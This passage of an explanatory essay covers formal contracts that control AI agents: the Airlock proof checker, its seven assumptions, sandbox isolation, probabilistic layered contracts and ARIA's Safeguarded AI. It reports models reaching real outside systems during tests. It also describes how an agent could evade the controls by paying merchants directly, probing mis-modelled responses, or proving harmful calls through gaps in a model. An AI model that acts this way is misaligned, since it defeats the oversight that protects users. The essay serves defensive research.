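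To define what the agent must prove, let a state s describe everything the contract concerns, such as money committed and documents sent. C(s) means that the state keeps the contract. Each tool comes with a model, and D(i, s, s′) means that the tool, given input i in state s, may pass through state s′ according to that model. The agent must prove the following for every state s that keeps the contract and fits what the agent can see:

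∃s′ D(i, s, s′) ∧ ∀s′ (D(i, s, s′) → C(s′))

The right-hand part requires every state the model allows, both during the call and at its end, to satisfy the contract. The left-hand part requires the model to allow at least one state. Without the left-hand part, a call the model didn't cover would satisfy the right-hand part vacuously, and the Airlock would run it with no guarantee about its effects.

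If the agent has already committed 900 euros of a 2,000-euro budget, it can prove that a new booking is within budget only if the booking is for 1,100 euros or less. It doesn't have to prove anything about its plan as a whole.

The world may change while the agent looks for a proof, so the Airlock keeps running a control routine between calls. This routine can correct problems or end the contract and refund the family. The agent's proof must remain valid after a stated number of these control steps.

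### Seven assumptions

The guarantees depend on seven assumptions, which Ciliberto and colleagues label A1 to A7. The failure examples below apply them to the travel contract.

| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A1, sound checking | The proof checker accepts only true statements | A bug in the checker lets a false proof through |
| A2, coverage | Each tool's model includes every state that can really occur while the tool runs | The booking tool can add a fee that its model omits |
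| A3, initialisation and control | The control routine starts the contract in a permitted state and keeps it in one between calls | The routine waits too long to begin the refund |
| A4, execution integrity | The Airlock runs as specified, and runs exactly the call whose proof it checked | Someone changes the hotel after the check |
| A5, fidelity | The state remains a true description of the world | The ledger shows 900 euros, but the provider has charged 1,000 |
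| A6, adequacy | If the state is true and keeps the contract, the world is safe | The clause limits hotel bills, but the family wanted a limit on the whole trip |
| A7, isolation | The agent affects the protected system only through calls that the Airlock runs | The agent has the card details and pays a merchant directly |

The world-safety theorem uses A1 to A6. It establishes that the world stays safe from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. The argument goes one operation at a time:

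1. The control routine starts the contract in a state that keeps it (A3) and truly describes the world (A5).
2. If the next operation is a tool call, the Airlock has checked a proof about that very call (A4), and what the proof establishes is true (A1). Every state the model allows therefore keeps the contract. If the operation is a control step, A3 gives the same result.
3. The model includes every state that really occurs (A2), so the actual states keep the contract too.
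4. Those states still describe the world truly (A5), so the world is safe (A6).
5. The operation ends in a state that keeps the contract, and the argument repeats for the next one.

The 30-day limit is a safety property, so the Airlock can enforce it by starting the settlement or the refund in time. The theorem does not guarantee that the agent will ever book the trip, which would be a liveness property.

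Payments show how someone might establish A5 and A6 in practice. Before the Airlock asks a payment provider to issue a payment with a spending limit, it enters that limit in a ledger. For every payment, this should give

amount charged ≤ limit issued ≤ limit in the ledger

The total amount charged is at most the ledger's total, which the contract keeps at or below 2,000 euros. The limit on the ledger's total depends on the Airlock's own code and its control of the account's credentials, but whether charges stay within that total depends on the provider. If the provider lets charges run 10% over their limits, charges could reach 2,200 euros when the ledger shows 2,000, so the Airlock would have to enter each payment at its limit plus 10%.

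Ciliberto and colleagues accept Smith's point that a proof relates a system only to a model of the world. They propose that the parties list every remaining condition before signing and record who is responsible for it, what evidence supports it and which risks they accept. Designers can package a tool with its model and proofs, and reuse the package in other contracts. To combine two packages, they must check that neither tool disturbs what the other relies on, much as in Jones's method for programs that share memory.

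The researchers provide machine-checked proofs of their results in the proof assistant Lean. They have not yet measured how often agents can find the required proofs in time, or how much work it takes to write such contracts.

### What isolation adds

Suppose the agent has the family's card details and pays a merchant 3,000 euros directly while the control routine is running. At least one of the other assumptions must then fail:

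- If the ledger does not change, it still shows spending within the budget, so it no longer describes the world and fidelity (A5) fails.
- If the ledger does change, but the model of the control routine left this possibility out, coverage (A2) fails.
- If the model included it, control (A3) fails, because the routine may now pass through a state that breaks the contract.

If the designers included everything the agent might do with the card in the tool models, and the agent could overspend during any call, then any call might end over budget and none would have a valid proof. The system might remain safe, but the agent could not do any work.

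Isolation avoids this. Ciliberto and colleagues compare running a tool with the agent present to running it on the same input with all the agent's processes switched off. Hotels, banks and other people carry on as usual in both. Under A7, nothing the agent does during the call can affect the world, the state or the running tool, so anything that can happen with the agent present can also happen with it absent.

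By the isolation lemma, if designers establish coverage and fidelity with no agent running, both hold for every agent, including a malicious one. None of the other assumptions then depends on the agent, so the family can switch to a different agent without a new safety argument. Similarly, the proof for the tank with the larger drain worked for every valve setting.

The lemma compares calls with the same input, so coverage still has to hold for every input the contract permits. A payment's input is only a recipient and an amount, but an email's input could be any text. If the agent may write to hotel staff, and the contract depends on what the staff do, the model has to allow for their response to every possible message. An isolated agent can search for a message whose response the designers modeled incorrectly, although it cannot make a true model false.

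Isolation is also stronger than necessary. An agent could keep direct access to a service if the models covered everything it might do there and the contract still held. Meeting these conditions is often harder than removing the access.

A7 is an assumption about a particular deployment. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest running the agent in a sandbox with no network connection, except perhaps to the company that runs its language model, and no access to the Airlock's files, memory or credentials. A proof about the travel contract can't show that the sandbox is configured correctly. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had entered real outside systems during security tests that had internet access from the start, although people had assumed they were cut off.

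### Probabilities for three layers

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) doubt that a yes-or-no guarantee makes sense for a whole system that contains a language model, because the model may produce different plans from the same instruction, sensors are noisy, and conditions change. They propose three contracts, each of which holds with some probability.

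In one example, a care robot has to visit three rooms, and three layers control it, each assuming what the previous layer guarantees. The user layer checks the robot's plan against the caregiver's instructions and the house rules. The operational layer then checks whether the robot is certified to work in the current conditions, and blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way there. The functional layer supervises the robot's movements and stops it when a resident steps into the corridor.

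Let p_U, p_O and p_F be the probabilities that the user, operational and functional layers deliver their guarantees. Even if we know nothing about how their failures are related,

P(safe) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2

If each of the three layers succeeds 95% of the time, the whole system is safe at least 85% of the time, and as much as 95% if the layers always fail together. The exact probability is p_U multiplied by the probability that the operational layer succeeds given that the user layer has, and then by the probability that the functional layer succeeds given that both others have.

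These probabilities are hard to estimate. Each step an agent takes depends on the earlier ones, so the steps are not independent samples. Errors in the three estimates combine, and layers that use the same language model may fail for the same reason. When a company replaces the model, it needs new estimates. The estimates are also based on the agent's past behavior, so they may be inaccurate if the agent starts looking for ways around a layer.

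The Airlock allows for every request the agent could make, so it doesn't need to estimate the agent's behaviour. But its theorem cannot account for a rare event outside the models. If the payment provider exceeds its limit once in a million payments, A5 is false, even though most families would accept the risk. A probability is more useful for such failures, because the provider's past record is evidence about them.

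Bensalem and colleagues also want guarantees to weaken in proportion to how badly an assumption fails, as they do with the tank's robust controllers. This requires measuring the size of a violation. An inflow of 7 litres a minute exceeds a cap of 5 by 2, but nobody has a comparable measure of how far a plan written in English departs from what a contract assumes.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that three layers are necessary because information becomes available at different times. Nobody can check the corridor before the robot has looked at it, or a movement before it has begun. This is a good argument against relying on a single check at the start, but it is less clear that every agent needs three separate components. The Airlock, for instance, checks each call against a recent reading of the world, and an agent that only books hotels has no movements to supervise. They also acknowledge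 that one component could contain the three stages implicitly.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more general programme in which AI systems come with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. In contract terms, the safety specification is the guarantee, and the assumption is that the world model is accurate.

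Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that formal verification will not work for the most serious threats. Proofs about an engineered disease, for example, would need far more detailed models and measurements of human bodies than anyone has. Someone would also have to keep inspecting the real system to check that it still matched the one in the proof.

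The reply is partly that a world model can include uncertainty, so that the proof limits the probability of harm instead of ruling it out, and partly that many tasks don't need a model of everything. Ciliberto and colleagues present their Airlock as a development of guaranteed safe AI that models only the quantities a contract concerns and leaves out the agent's reasoning.

The reply is convincing for the travel budget because every payment must go through an account the Airlock controls. It is much weaker for a requirement such as "this advice will not hurt anybody", because advice can cause harm through any number of people and there is no single quantity to limit.

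The best-known attempt to put the programme into practice is Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. ARIA had planned to pay a dedicated team to develop the machine-learning capabilities the project needed, but it stopped the selection process in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. ARIA (2025) explained that, given the progress of the latest general-purpose models, many of these capabilities now seemed likely to arrive soon anyway.

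The programme then put more effort into its tools for modelling and proof. Nora Ammann has since become its director and written a second version of its thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*. The emphasis has moved towards applications, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page names cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely places to start. Engineers in both fields already have precise models of much of what they build. The call for proposals on that page provides for quarterly reviews, with funding for a small number of projects.

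### If proofs become cheap

ARIA's prediction about capabilities has held up well for proofs. AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of theorems that had been open for decades. The labour of writing proofs was long a major reason not to use formal methods. As AI reduces that labour, the assumptions may now be the main weakness.

For a system like the Airlock, the environment assumptions are probably harder to get right than the proofs, though finding a proof before it expires may still be difficult for some calls. The bugs Fonseca and colleagues found in verified systems were already concentrated outside the proved protocols, when people still did most of the proving. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't ensure that a payment provider keeps to its limits or that a sandbox is disconnected from the internet.

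Better provers can shorten the list of assumptions. With enough proving capacity, designers could verify the control routine, the code that records payments and perhaps the sandbox software, all of which they might otherwise have trusted. AI systems can also look for faults in a contract before anyone signs it. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest searching for outcomes that satisfy every clause but that nobody would want, such as a flight and a hotel booked for different weeks.

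The agent may have a powerful prover too. It needs to prove only that a call is safe according to the models, so if a model is wrong, the agent may be able to produce a correct proof for a harmful call. If the model of the booking tool leaves out a city tax of 60 euros, an agent that has committed 1,950 euros can prove that a 50-euro booking is within the budget, and the family will pay 2,060. That proof takes only simple arithmetic. With a stronger prover, the agent could justify more complicated combinations of calls, including some that are harmful because several models are wrong at once.
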